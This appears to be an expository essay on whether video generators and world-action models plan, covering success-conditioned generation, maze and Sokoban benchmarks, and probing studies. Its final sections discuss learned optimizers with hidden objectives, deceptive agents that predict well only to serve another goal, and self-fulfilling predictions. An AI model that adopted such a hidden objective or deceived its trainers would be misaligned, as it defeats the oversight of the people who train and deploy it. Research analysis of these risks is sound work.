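The generator supplies $p(\tau)$, the probability of each future given its training data. Multiplying by $p(G\mid\tau)$ removes the failures and scales up the rest. Diffuser's two ways of setting an objective both approximate this formula, and in UniPi a caption such as "the robot puts the cup in the bowl" has roughly the same effect.

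To see what the reweighting does, consider one step, in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and the world moves to state $s'$. If the state contains everything relevant, then

$$p(a\mid s,G)=p(a\mid s)\,\frac{p(G\mid s,a)}{p(G\mid s)},\qquad p(s'\mid s,a,G)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{p(G\mid s')}{p(G\mid s,a)}$$

The left-hand formula suits planning because it starts from what people usually do and makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to success. The right-hand formula changes how the world responds to actions. Among futures that end well, coins land the right way up and slippery cups stay in the gripper. The agent can use the new probabilities to choose its actions, but everything else will still happen with its original probabilities.

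When each action has only one possible result, the right-hand formula changes nothing, because success doesn't depend on luck. If the model is accurate, the actions in any successful future it generates will also succeed when carried out from the same starting point. Diffuser's mazes are close to this case, and so are simulated block-stacking tasks, as long as the gripper keeps hold of the block.

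### Two routes

Luck makes a large difference in a simple example. People travel to a town by either a risky route or a safe one. They take the risky route 90% of the time, perhaps because it is shorter, and it gets them there in 30% of cases. The safe route works in 90% of cases. Out of 1,000 trips:

| Route | Trips | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 900 | 270 |
| Safe | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 |

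A robot that imitates people arrives 36% of the time. Suppose it prompts a perfect generator for a video in which the traveller arrives, then follows the route shown. Of the 360 successful trips, 270 were risky, so the video shows the risky route 75% of the time. The robot's chance of arriving is $0.75\times0.3+0.25\times0.9$, or 45%. That is better than imitation but half the 90% chance it would have by always taking the safe route.

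The improvement is no accident. If $q$ is the chance of success of whichever action people choose, copying successes works with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb E[q^2]}{\mathbb E[q]}=\mathbb E[q]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathbb E[q]}$$

which here is $0.36+0.0324/0.36=0.45$. For a single choice like this one, copying successes can't do worse than copying everything, and it does better whenever some of the actions people take work better than others.

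Every one of these videos ends with an arrival, so a video of the risky route doesn't show that the route fails 70% of the time. Generating eight videos and picking the best-looking one, as 1X did, wouldn't help, since there are no visible mistakes to reject. Following the majority of the videos would be worse, because the robot would always take the risky route and arrive 30% of the time. A larger model or more footage wouldn't help either, since 75% is already the correct share of successful trips that took the risky route. An action-conditioned simulator built from the same data could show the risky route failing in 70% of rollouts, and the robot would then only need to compare the routes to pick the safe one.

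*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, calls this behaviour risk-seeking. Its remedy is to hold the world's responses at their true probabilities and let the inference change only the actions. Suppose that arriving is worth $\beta$ and failing is worth nothing. With exact inference, the weight of a route with success rate $q_a$ is the first expression below, and with the remedy it is the second:

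$$p(a)\,\big[q_a e^{\beta}+(1-q_a)\big],\qquad p(a)\,e^{\beta q_a}$$

With exact inference and $\beta=10$, the robot still takes the risky route 75% of the time, and raising $\beta$ doesn't help. With the remedy, it takes that route about 2% of the time and arrives 89% of the time. But the remedy requires $q_a$, the success rate of each route, which a video of success doesn't show.

The robot can also improve by repeatedly making real trips with its new habits and learning from its own successes. Over two rounds, its chance of taking the risky route falls from 75% to 50% and then 25%, while its success rate rises from 45% to 60% and then 75%. 1X hopes for something like this when it describes NEO learning from its own experience. The gain comes from trying routes and seeing some attempts fail, so the robot can't get it by generating more videos of success.

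### You can't count on luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the same problem in models that choose an action by predicting what usually comes before a high score. In its smallest example, one action always scores 1, while a gamble scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model that aims for a score of 1 will sometimes gamble, because many of the recorded scores of 1 came from gambling. In the experiment, its average score was about zero.

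They also tested a simplified version of 2048, a number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. A model that aimed to win did so 57% of the time. Increasing the training data from 5% of the frames to all 5 million made no difference.

They proved when the approach does work, assuming unlimited data. A model can reliably reach a goal $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)$$

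Once we know the actions, learning that the goal was reached must tell us nothing more about what happened in the world. The goal "arrive in town" fails this test, but "take a route that works 90% of the time" passes.

Their remedy, ESPER, turns the first kind of goal into the second. It sorts recordings into groups so that knowing the group doesn't help a second network predict how the world responded. This forces the groups to reflect what the agent did. ESPER then calculates each group's average score and trains the model to aim for a high average. In the example with two routes, each route would be a group, with averages of 30% and 90%, and asking for 90% would lead to the safe route. ESPER won 81% of the time at 2048 and never gambled away its reward in the small example. Paster and colleagues note that they didn't test visual goals. For a visual goal such as a video of a cup in a bowl,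 it is less clear what an average would be.

### What the people in the video knew

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a different error that arises when the people in the recordings had information that the model lacks. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts the prize with certainty, but it gets the frog half the time. It has treated its own choice as evidence about what the boxes contain, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion.

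The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, like forcing the driver to brake in the example with hidden obstacles. If $\theta$ is the position of the prize, then

$$p(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)=\tfrac12$$

The same paper explains why asking for success also produces a delusion. Someone chose the goal, but the model treats it as an observed fact and draws conclusions about the world from it.

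Copying only successful trips can work worse than copying all trips when the people in the recordings knew more than the robot does. Suppose the risky route crosses a drawbridge that is passable 30% of the time. Local drivers hear on the radio whether it is passable, take it when it is, and otherwise take the safe route. They arrive in 93% of trips. A robot without a radio that copies all their trips arrives 72% of the time. If it copies only the successful ones, it takes the bridge slightly more often, because all the recorded failures were on the safe route, and its success rate drops to 71%.

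ESPER would do even worse. It assumes that the model's input includes everything relevant, so it would give the bridge a success rate of 100% and send the robot there every time, but the robot would arrive on only 30% of trips.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, counterfactual teaching. The model acts during training, and then an expert who can see the hidden fact reveals what the right action would have been. The training program adjusts the probability the model gives to that action, but the model still sees the results of the action it took. This teaches it to learn from what its actions lead to but infer nothing from having chosen them. The method requires an expert during training, and the researchers consider the problem open when only recordings are available, such as videos from the internet. They add that the error is small when the observations reveal the hidden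 fact, as they would if the robot's camera could see the bridge.

### Robots that always seem to succeed

Real world-action models show signs of the same optimism. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations in a simulator, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and ran each altered sequence to see whether it still worked. They then had Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, predict how well each sequence would go. On one set of tasks, it predicted success for 79% of the 484 sequences that had failed. Its predictions were no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes.

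*MiraBench* (2026) gives an even clearer example, in which the video generator Wan2.2 received a prompt describing a robot failing to lift a milk carton but generated a video of the robot lifting it. 1X likewise reports videos that show the robot succeeding when the real robot reaches too far or not far enough.

Some of these failures, unlike those in the example of the two routes, are not due to luck. A loose grip may fail every time, and a model that had learned the effects of actions would show it failing. But the cause is related, because a collection of successful demonstrations leaves out the failures, which correspond to the 640 trips that didn't arrive. A model that imitates the collection is therefore copying successes, whether or not it generates video.

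Xu and colleagues trained the model further on altered sequences, including failures and successes. The share of failures it misclassified as successes fell to 30%, although it also became somewhat more likely to reject sequences that worked. Failures made by altering a successful demonstration improved the model far more than the same number of failures from the robot's ordinary attempts, probably because they show what a different action would have led to from the same start. The robot's success rate did not improve.

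*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) deals with overoptimistic videos by adding back a simulator, in this case an action-conditioned world model. The program searches for a sequence of actions that stays close to the generated video but is feasible under that model. In simulated tasks, this worked better than inferring the actions directly from the video, especially when the tasks were long.

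### Who did the planning?

When a generator produces a good video of a robot clearing a table, it may have worked out which actions would clear the table. It may instead have reproduced the kinds of actions people take when they clear tables, in which case the people who made the recordings did the planning.

For DreamZero and UniPi, the second reading explains more. People operating a robot choose movements for their results, and UniPi's scripted program was built to complete its tasks. The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose model's success rate on a group of tasks was 6.3% without training on videos of those tasks and 69.9% after training on such videos, even with no record of the actions. A system that could work out solutions from its knowledge of physics shouldn't have needed the videos so much. Ye and colleagues also found that 12 minutes of video of people doing unfamiliar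 tasks raised DreamZero's progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%. They describe DreamZero as mainly a "System 1" model, psychology's term for fast, automatic responses, and suggest adding a separate planner for long tasks.

DreamZero's progress on tasks its robot had never practised somewhat supports the first reading. But Wan2.1 was trained on a huge amount of internet video, which very probably includes people untying their shoes and ironing.

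*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* presents the world-action model as the formal version of Craik's idea. But Craik's organism tries out several alternatives and concludes which is best, while DreamZero normally generates one future and acts on it.

Diffuser, by contrast, reached goals and earned rewards for which it had no demonstrations, and its reward network can be replaced without retraining the model. The recordings supplied parts of its routes, but nobody in them had planned a whole route of that kind. So a generator can plan without a separate search, as long as an objective steers what it generates. A caption steers more weakly. It makes the generator more likely to produce what has worked for people, which in the two-route example lowers the share of risky trips only from 90% to 75%.

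Better evidence would come from tasks in which the obvious action fails. In *Goal Force* (2026), a user asks for a physical result, such as a push on a particular object, and a video model has to show a chain of events leading to it. In 22 test scenes, something blocks certain objects from starting the chain, and the researchers count how often the model picks one that is free to move. They regard its success as a form of visual planning. That description is reasonable if the model picks the free object because the blocked one couldn't deliver the push. But a model could also pass by learning that blocked objects seldom move.

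A version of the two-route problem in which the better action is rare in the training videos and both actions sometimes succeed would separate these explanations more cleanly. When asked for a video of success, a generator that reproduces what worked for people would show the safe route about 25% of the time, while one that compares the routes would show it nearly every time.

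## Do video generators plan while they generate?

Mazes are a convenient version of the two-route problem because a program can check whether the route in a video reaches the exit. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 mazes and dozens of other visual tasks, none of which it had been trained for. Veo 3 is a later version of the generator that Google DeepMind used to test robot policies.

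### Puzzles as a test

Each maze video began with a picture of the maze, and the prompt asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle. With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Ten attempts make the task much easier, though. If all the mazes were equally hard, a generator that succeeded in one attempt out of seven would also solve about 78% of them.

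Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the pictures, so the maze results more likely come from the video generator. Veo 3 did worse than guessing on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating a shape.

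Later tests are harder. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gen-ViRe, a benchmark with 72 prompts in six categories, one of which is multi-step planning, such as changing a light bulb. In the seven generators tested, reasoning lagged well behind visual quality. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic pictures and 27 kinds of task, from driving a toy car through a maze to packing a beach bag. Its score multiplies how far the video gets towards the goal by how well it keeps to the rules, so a car that reaches the exit through a wall loses points. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 1,000 mazes and 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

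| Generator | VGI-Bench score (out of 100) | Mazes solved | Sokoban levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | not tested | not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 3.1% | 0% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 26.0% | 0% |

He et al. chose tasks that some leading generators could solve and others couldn't, so the first column is better for comparing generators than for judging how capable they are overall. Putting the full solution in the prompt helped only a little, so many failures must come from drawing the solution rather than finding it. Both high and low scores are weak evidence about whether a model plans, because a video shows a route but not how the model arrived at it.

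### The route settles early

Researchers can learn more by looking at a video before it is finished. A decoder can turn the network's prediction at any denoising step into a blurry video. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky did this in *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) for two open models, Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, on more than 480 mazes. In most of these, an elf must reach a gift without stepping on squares of frozen lake. The rest come from VR-Bench, a set of maze puzzles introduced in *Reasoning via Video* (2025).

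To compare an early prediction with the finished clip, a program counts how much movement each square of the maze contains over the whole video. This gives a list of numbers, $\mathbf m^{(t)}$, for the prediction at step $t$ and another, $\mathbf m^{(T)}$, for the finished clip. Their similarity is

$$C=\frac{\mathbf m^{(t)}\cdot\mathbf m^{(T)}}{\lVert\mathbf m^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf m^{(T)}\rVert}$$

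which is 1 if the movement has the same distribution over the squares and 0 if the two have no moving squares in common. Across 163 mazes of 4×4 squares, the average for Wan2.2 was already 93% at step 5 of 40, and nearly 100% by step 10. The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture. HunyuanVideo-1.5, which uses only eight steps, showed a similar pattern relative to the length of its schedule.

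The seed strongly influences the route. Newman and colleagues found that routes from different seeds differed by 68% on average. They then took single seeds, added fresh noise to the predicted clip partway through generation, and let the model finish it again. The new routes differed by at most 25% and stayed fairly similar even with noise added after the first step.

Long routes caused most of the failures. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine moves, but success fell sharply beyond 10 to 12 moves and was below 10% for mazes that needed 13 or more. The number of lake squares made almost no difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that the five-second clip is too short for the elf to finish a long route. If so, the drop doesn't show that the model can't find long routes.

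### Screening and chaining

Since the route appears so early, it is wasteful to finish every clip. Newman and colleagues instead ran many seeds for a few steps, scored the blurry predictions with a separate program and finished only the best one or two. The computing power needed for ten full clips is enough to try 73 seeds for five steps each and finish one of them. The checking program knows where the elf, the gift and the lake squares are. It gives each prediction a score of

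$$1-\frac{d_1}{d_0}-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where $d_0$ is the elf's distance from the gift in the first frame and $d_1$ its distance in the last, both counted in squares along rows and columns, and $\lambda$ is the share of frames in which the elf is on the lake. An elf that reaches the gift legally scores 1. One that gets there but spends 30% of the frames on the lake scores 0.85.

For longer routes they added chaining. The program takes the last frame of a clip in which the elf has made legal progress and uses it as the opening picture of the next clip, for up to three rounds. These are the shares of mazes that Wan2.2 solved with at least one of two selected clips:

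| Maze size | Choosing among full clips | Screening early routes | Screening and chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 6×6 | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8×8 | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
| 10×10 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

On mazes that needed 10 to 13 moves, screening raised success from 7% to 16%, and adding chaining raised it to 67%. Chaining may use three times as much computing power, so part of that gain could come from extra attempts. On longer mazes, chaining raised success only from 2.4% to 14.6%, because errors build up from one clip to the next.

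The complete system is a planner because it generates alternative routes, scores them by where the elf ends up and keeps the best. But the checking program supplies the objective and selects the route, while Wan2.2 only generates candidates, much as a robot policy generates candidate movements for a search. The jump from 7% to 67% shows that Wan2.2 produces good short routes often enough for a checker to find them, but not that it produces them because they are good.

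### What would count as planning inside the generator?

To plan by itself, a generator would have to represent internally at least two possible courses of action and the result of each. It would also have to compare those results with the goal, and the finished video would have to depend on the comparison. None of this requires a separate search program, and it could all happen within a single denoising step, since the network has dozens of layers.

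Early commitment to a route is consistent with planning, but equally consistent with habit. A commuter who always takes the same road has chosen a route before starting the car, just like one who has compared the traffic reports. Newman and colleagues also cite a series of studies showing that image generators form the overall layout of a picture before its details. A route is part of a maze video's layout, so it would probably appear early whether or not the model planned it.

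The seed's influence is weak evidence that the model doesn't compare routes, because a model that did should reject bad routes whatever noise it started from. But a planner could also choose at random among routes that work equally well.

The most informative mazes for this question are the few in which a habit of heading for the gift would lead to a different route from comparing routes. In four "decoy" mazes, one square of lake separates the gift from the elf's starting square, and the legal way round takes four or five moves. That is well within the model's range, yet only 6% of seeds produced a solution. In the most common failure, the elf walked straight across the lake. When the lake covered more than three quarters of the maze and left a single corridor, 69% of seeds succeeded. Wan2.2 can evidently follow a corridor when it is the only route, but it does badly when the obvious route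 is wrong. A habit of heading for the gift would explain both results. Alternatively, the model may compare routes but give too little weight to the instruction to avoid the lake.

In two other mazes, where a wall of lake forced a detour of eight moves, 29% of seeds succeeded. In 80% of the failures, the gift slid towards the elf. We should expect this distortion when a prompt asks for a video of success, because the request can change how the world behaves as well as what the agent does. These videos end as the prompt requested, but they wouldn't work as plans in a maze where the gift stays still.

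### Several routes in one blurry picture

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that generators compare alternatives. They decoded early predictions from several open models, mainly a version of Wan2.2 with extra training on puzzle videos. In one example, a robot's upper and lower routes through a maze are both faintly visible at first, and then the upper one fades. In a game of noughts and crosses, several possible winning squares light up before one remains. The researchers found more than one candidate solution in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected. They compare the process to breadth-first search, in which a program extends many routes at once and drops those that fail.

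Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model reasons from one frame to the next, as a language model can reason step by step in text. Wang and colleagues argue that the reasoning happens from one denoising step to the next, across all frames together. When they replaced the model's working copy of the whole clip with random noise at a single denoising step, its benchmark score fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame at every step did much less harm, because the network could repair that frame from its neighbours. This is decent evidence about where the solution forms, but wiping every frame would also ruin a video that involved no comparison.

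The faint routes have a simpler explanation too. An early prediction is roughly an average of the possible clips, and if those clips follow several different routes, the average contains all of them:

$$f_\theta(z_\tau,\tau,c)\approx\sum_k p(k\mid z_\tau,c)\,m_k,\qquad p(k\mid z_\tau,c)\propto p(k\mid c)\,p(z_\tau\mid k,c)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the noisy clip, $c$ is the prompt and opening picture, and $m_k$ is the average of the clips in which the robot takes route $k$. Suppose the model gives the upper route a probability of 0.3 and the lower one 0.7. At the start, the noise fits both routes equally well, so the prediction shows the robot on both, at 30% and 70% strength. As denoising continues, the partly formed clip fits one route better and better and the other fades, which can happen without the model checking where the upper route leads.

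In response to a similar objection, Wang and colleagues argue that these candidates are sensible solutions, whereas ordinary blur has no clear meaning. They add that the model trained on puzzles shows more of these candidates. But an average of sensible clips would also contain sensible candidates, and a model trained on puzzles should give more of them a substantial probability.

The averaging explanation doesn't rule out planning, because it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the 0.3 and the 0.7. To give a tempting dead end a probability of zero in an unfamiliar maze, a model would have to take account of where the dead end leads, by comparing routes or by some shortcut that gives the same answer. But a model that had learned to head for the goal could produce the same faint routes without taking account of where they lead.

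### Do later steps correct mistakes?

If a generator evaluates candidate solutions while generating, it should sometimes replace a wrong solution with a right one. Wang and colleagues describe selected examples of this, including a puzzle with rotated cubes in which the first prediction has the wrong number of cubes and later ones have the right number.

He and colleagues decoded predictions from four open models at seven points between the first denoising step and the fortieth, and recorded whether the visible solution changed from one point to the next. At most 1% of clips went from wrong to right in any interval. Changes from one wrong solution to another were far more common, reaching 24.8% between steps 10 and 20. In the second half of denoising, 90.6% of clips kept the same solution.

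The published percentages fit a sample of 117 clips. If that was the sample size, answers changed from wrong to right 2 times across all the intervals, from right to wrong 5 times, and from one wrong answer to another 95 times. A comparison that worked even moderately well should have produced more corrections than new mistakes. The many changes after step 10 also suggest that early commitment is weaker in these more varied tasks than in small mazes. Still, the models that He and colleagues tested were poor at the tasks, and the puzzle-trained model behind most of Wang and colleagues' examples is better at such puzzles. Models could also plan before any solution becomes visible, which would leave few corrections to see.

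### A generator trained on results

Some newer models have been trained by comparing the results of different attempts. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small version of Wan2.2 on videos of solved puzzles. They then had it generate 16 videos for each puzzle, scored them with a program that applied the puzzle's rules, and trained the model to make the better ones more likely. Success rose from 66.1% to 72.2% on mazes and from 2.9% to 6.1% on Sokoban. Applying this second stage of training to only the first 10 of 20 denoising steps worked about as well as applying it to all 20 (72.2% and 72.3% on mazes), which agrees with Newman and colleagues' finding that the route settles early.

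*Wan-R1* (2026) reports that similar training beat imitation by up to 51.4 percentage points on unfamiliar types of maze. Memorizing particular routes would not easily explain such a large gain. But the scoring program made its comparisons during training, so the finished model may resemble Dreamer 4's policy, a reflex that planning produced. It could have learned a good general rule for mazes that it applies without evaluating alternatives when it generates a new clip.

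### Finding a plan and changing it

Evidence from inside a video generator's network could settle the question. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a good precedent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where they studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no separate world model or search program. The network played as if it planned, and it solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. They wanted to know whether it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and used them to choose its moves.

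The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Both did much better than probes that received only the board, so the network itself must have worked out much of this information. Together, the predictions looked like plans, with lines of arrows leading from boxes to targets. The plans grew from both ends at once, and some changed when the first route turned out to be impossible. They also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

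Then the researchers altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could. If $g$ is the network's activity at a square and $w_k$ is the direction in that activity that a probe associates with plan $k$, the change is simply

$$g'=g+w_k$$

They used it to mark the short path as one the player would never take and to point the first step towards the long one. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30% of cases. For boxes, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

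This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaces a bad plan with a better one. The intervention changed the plan itself, not the network's prediction of the plan's outcome.

Parts of the method already work on video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes can detect from a generator's internal activity whether a video is physically plausible. The researchers also corrupted parts of the network to see how the result changed. Wang and colleagues could reverse which object the model picked out by swapping the activity of a single middle layer between two scenes. This shows where the network represents its target, but not that it compared what would happen with each object. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality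 in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses probes to predict the quality of a driving route before the model finishes generating it. The paper notes that reading information from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

A decisive test would change the model's internal prediction of whether a route is open and check whether the model then generates a different route. Researchers could take an open model that solves most mazes, such as Zhu and colleagues', and give it mazes with a short and a long route to the goal. Mazes suit this test better than Sokoban, where the model currently fails nearly every level. Researchers would train probes to detect, during the first few denoising steps, whether each route is open at the far end, including the route that doesn't appear in the finished clip. They would then keep the picture, prompt and seed the same and change only the model's internal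 record of the short route, so that it registers as blocked instead of open. If the model compares routes by where they lead, the new clip should show the long route. Random changes of the same size shouldn't have this effect, and neither should the same change when the long route is also blocked.

A model could pass this part of the test by habitually avoiding anything it represents as blocked. To rule that out, the researchers would also need a model that can follow a prompt to end up in a dead end instead. Marking the short route as blocked should then make the model more likely to take it.

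## Could a video simulator come to pursue plans of its own?

A generator that passed both parts of this test would be planning, but only towards whatever goal the prompt gave a character in the video. To pursue plans of its own, a system would need an objective that stays the same across prompts, and it would have to choose its output for its effects outside the video.

### Whose objective is it?

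When a video shows burglars preparing a break-in, the goal belongs to the burglars, and the generator doesn't have to plan anything to draw them.

To depict an expert such as a chess grandmaster, a video generator may have to work out a good move. It then selects the move only for its consequences on the board. If the player were a beginner, an accurate generator would produce a beginner's blunder, even if it could have found a better move.

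Another system can also use a simulator. A person chose the photograph that V-JEPA 2's planner aimed for, and the predictor would have made the same predictions if that person had chosen a different one.

Finally, engineers can train a model on what its output does in the world, for example by reinforcing movements that put a real cup into a real bowl. Training then selects outputs for their effects. The finished model may also select outputs for their effects, or it may respond by reflex, as Dreamer 4's policy probably does.

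| Case | Whose objective? | Does anything select the output for its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| A video shows someone planning | The character's | No |
| A generator works out an expert's move | The expert's | Yes, but only for effects inside the video |
| A planner consults a simulator | The planner's, usually set by a user | The planner does, the simulator doesn't |
| Training rewards a model for real results | The engineers', or whatever the model learned instead | Training does, and the finished model might |

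### Why prediction alone gives no reason to steer

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a powerful model that only predicts. It deals mainly with large language models but assumes that the model can also handle images, audio and video. It describes any training set as the view from a set of "cameras". For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure for collecting text from the internet. The description fits a video generator even better, because much of its data comes from real cameras.

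They describe a pure predictor as myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can. It never makes one prediction worse to make later ones easier, and it has no reason to turn the world into a giant computer for making predictions.

The main reason to expect this from a video generator is the way it learns. Training reduces an error of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

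where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the real clip, $\ell$ measures the error and $D$ is the collection of recordings. The weights $\theta$ affect the prediction but not $D$, because people filmed the clips beforehand. Suppose a change in the weights would make the generator produce videos that persuade people to lead more predictable lives. Nobody watches the output during training, so the change can't reduce the error, and it will increase the error wherever it makes the output less like the real clip. In standard diffusion training, the network doesn't even produce a whole clip of its own, because it only cleans up real ones.

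Hubinger and colleagues also endorse the prediction orthogonality thesis, the idea that a model trained to predict can depict agents with any objective without adopting that objective. The generator that depicts both grandmasters and beginners is an example.

This is a good argument about what training rewards, but it doesn't establish what kind of network training produces, because many different networks could predict the recordings equally well and behave differently afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this. They list several things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only because doing so serves some other goal.

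Some video models are also trained in less restrictive ways. A generator trained to fool a second network that detects fakes has some freedom in what it shows, and it may do better by keeping hands out of the picture than by learning to draw them. That would be a kind of steering, but it would affect only the picture.

### Objectives that nobody specified

The idea of a hidden objective goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most neural networks probably aren't optimizers either. But training could produce a network that runs its own search,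 and its objective might differ from the one the engineers used in training.

Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

They also offer a simple model of when training would produce an internal search. Training has a total of $P$ units of effort to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. It can tune the network's response to each kind separately, or spend $f(x)$ units on building a search that contributes $x$ units of effort in every situation. The best choice is

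$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 5, and the search supplies 0.5% of the total effort in each situation. With 100 kinds, the best $x$ is 50, and the search supplies 40%. With 1,000, all the effort should go into building the search. Learning a general method therefore becomes more useful as the task becomes more varied.

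"Risks from Learned Optimization" covers machine learning in general, mostly with reinforcement learning in mind, but some of the conditions it links to learned planning clearly apply to video. Few tasks are more varied than continuing any clip on any subject. Predicting what people do may require something like human judgement, including motives. A system can also search more easily if it can save intermediate results, and a diffusion model passes a partly formed clip from each denoising step to the next. But a limit on computing time favours ready-made responses over search, and a generator has a fixed number of layers and steps.

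Even if a generator does search, its objective may still be to predict. A network that solves a maze to work out what a good player would do is searching for the most likely video. It would be more worrying if the network's objective matched prediction only on the training data. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, often predicted success for actions that failed. This could reflect an objective that favors success over accuracy, but a shortage of failures in the training data would explain it without one, and predictions improved when Xu and colleagues added failures. Under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, a system's internal structure determines whether it is an optimizer, so optimistic videos can't settle the matter.

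The 2023 paper gives reasons to think that a hidden objective is less likely in a pure predictor than in other systems. A deceptive model has to infer what training rewards, and this indirect route has an advantage over learning the task directly only if the task is hard to specify. Satisfying human preferences is hard to specify, even in a network that contains a lot of information about the world, but predicting the next observation is easy to specify. The model would also need to represent its own situation and have goals about the future, and training it to predict recordings does little to encourage either. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model that predicts people needs some mechanism for representing long-term plans, which further training could repurpose. Predicting footage of hands clearing a table probably requires less of this mechanism than predicting a politician's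 letters.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The other objection applies even if the model has no hidden objective. It comes from a story by the researcher Abram Demski about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose predictions can cause what they predict. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in a share price. Investors who trust the prediction sell their shares, which makes the price fall.

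Suppose a shop shows its customers a generated video of tomorrow's shelves. When the video shows full shelves, people shop as usual, and the shelves stay full on 90% of days. When it shows empty shelves, people rush to stock up, and the shelves are empty on 95% of days. A generator trained on footage from before the screen existed would show full shelves, because that was the usual outcome. If engineers kept training it on what happened after each video, its most accurate policy would be to show empty shelves every day. With that policy, it would be right more often, but the shop would have shortages on 95% of days instead of 10%.

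Lukas Finnveden drew much the same distinction in a discussion of John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. Training should eventually favour models that find self-fulfilling predictions if predictions affect the results during training, but it probably won't if it uses only data that the predictions can't affect and the weights then stay fixed.

Hubinger and colleagues are less reassured by fixed data. Old recordings contain no examples of the model's prediction changing the outcome, but they also don't train the model to ignore such an effect. A model that has learned about predictors might therefore take its own influence into account once people start using it. John_Maxwell thinks a predictor could represent itself as just another object in the world, with no special connection to its own output. Hubinger replied that training favours simple networks, and that it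 is simpler to use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor, though neither had experimental evidence.

Demski added that self-fulfilling predictions can arise without anyone searching for them. If someone often does what the machine predicts, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next prediction influences them more strongly, until they settle into a stable habit that the machine predicts.

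These arguments concern predictors in general, and their relevance to video depends on who acts on the predictions. An ordinary Sora clip has almost no effect on the footage that OpenAI will later use for training. But when a robot plans with a video model and learns from its own experience, the model's predictions affect its later training data. If the model wrongly predicts that a grasp will fail, the planner avoids that grasp, so the robot never records it succeeding and the error goes uncorrected. This can happen even though the model has no goal. Making the robot occasionally try actions that the model predicts will fail would help.

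### What reinforcement learning changes

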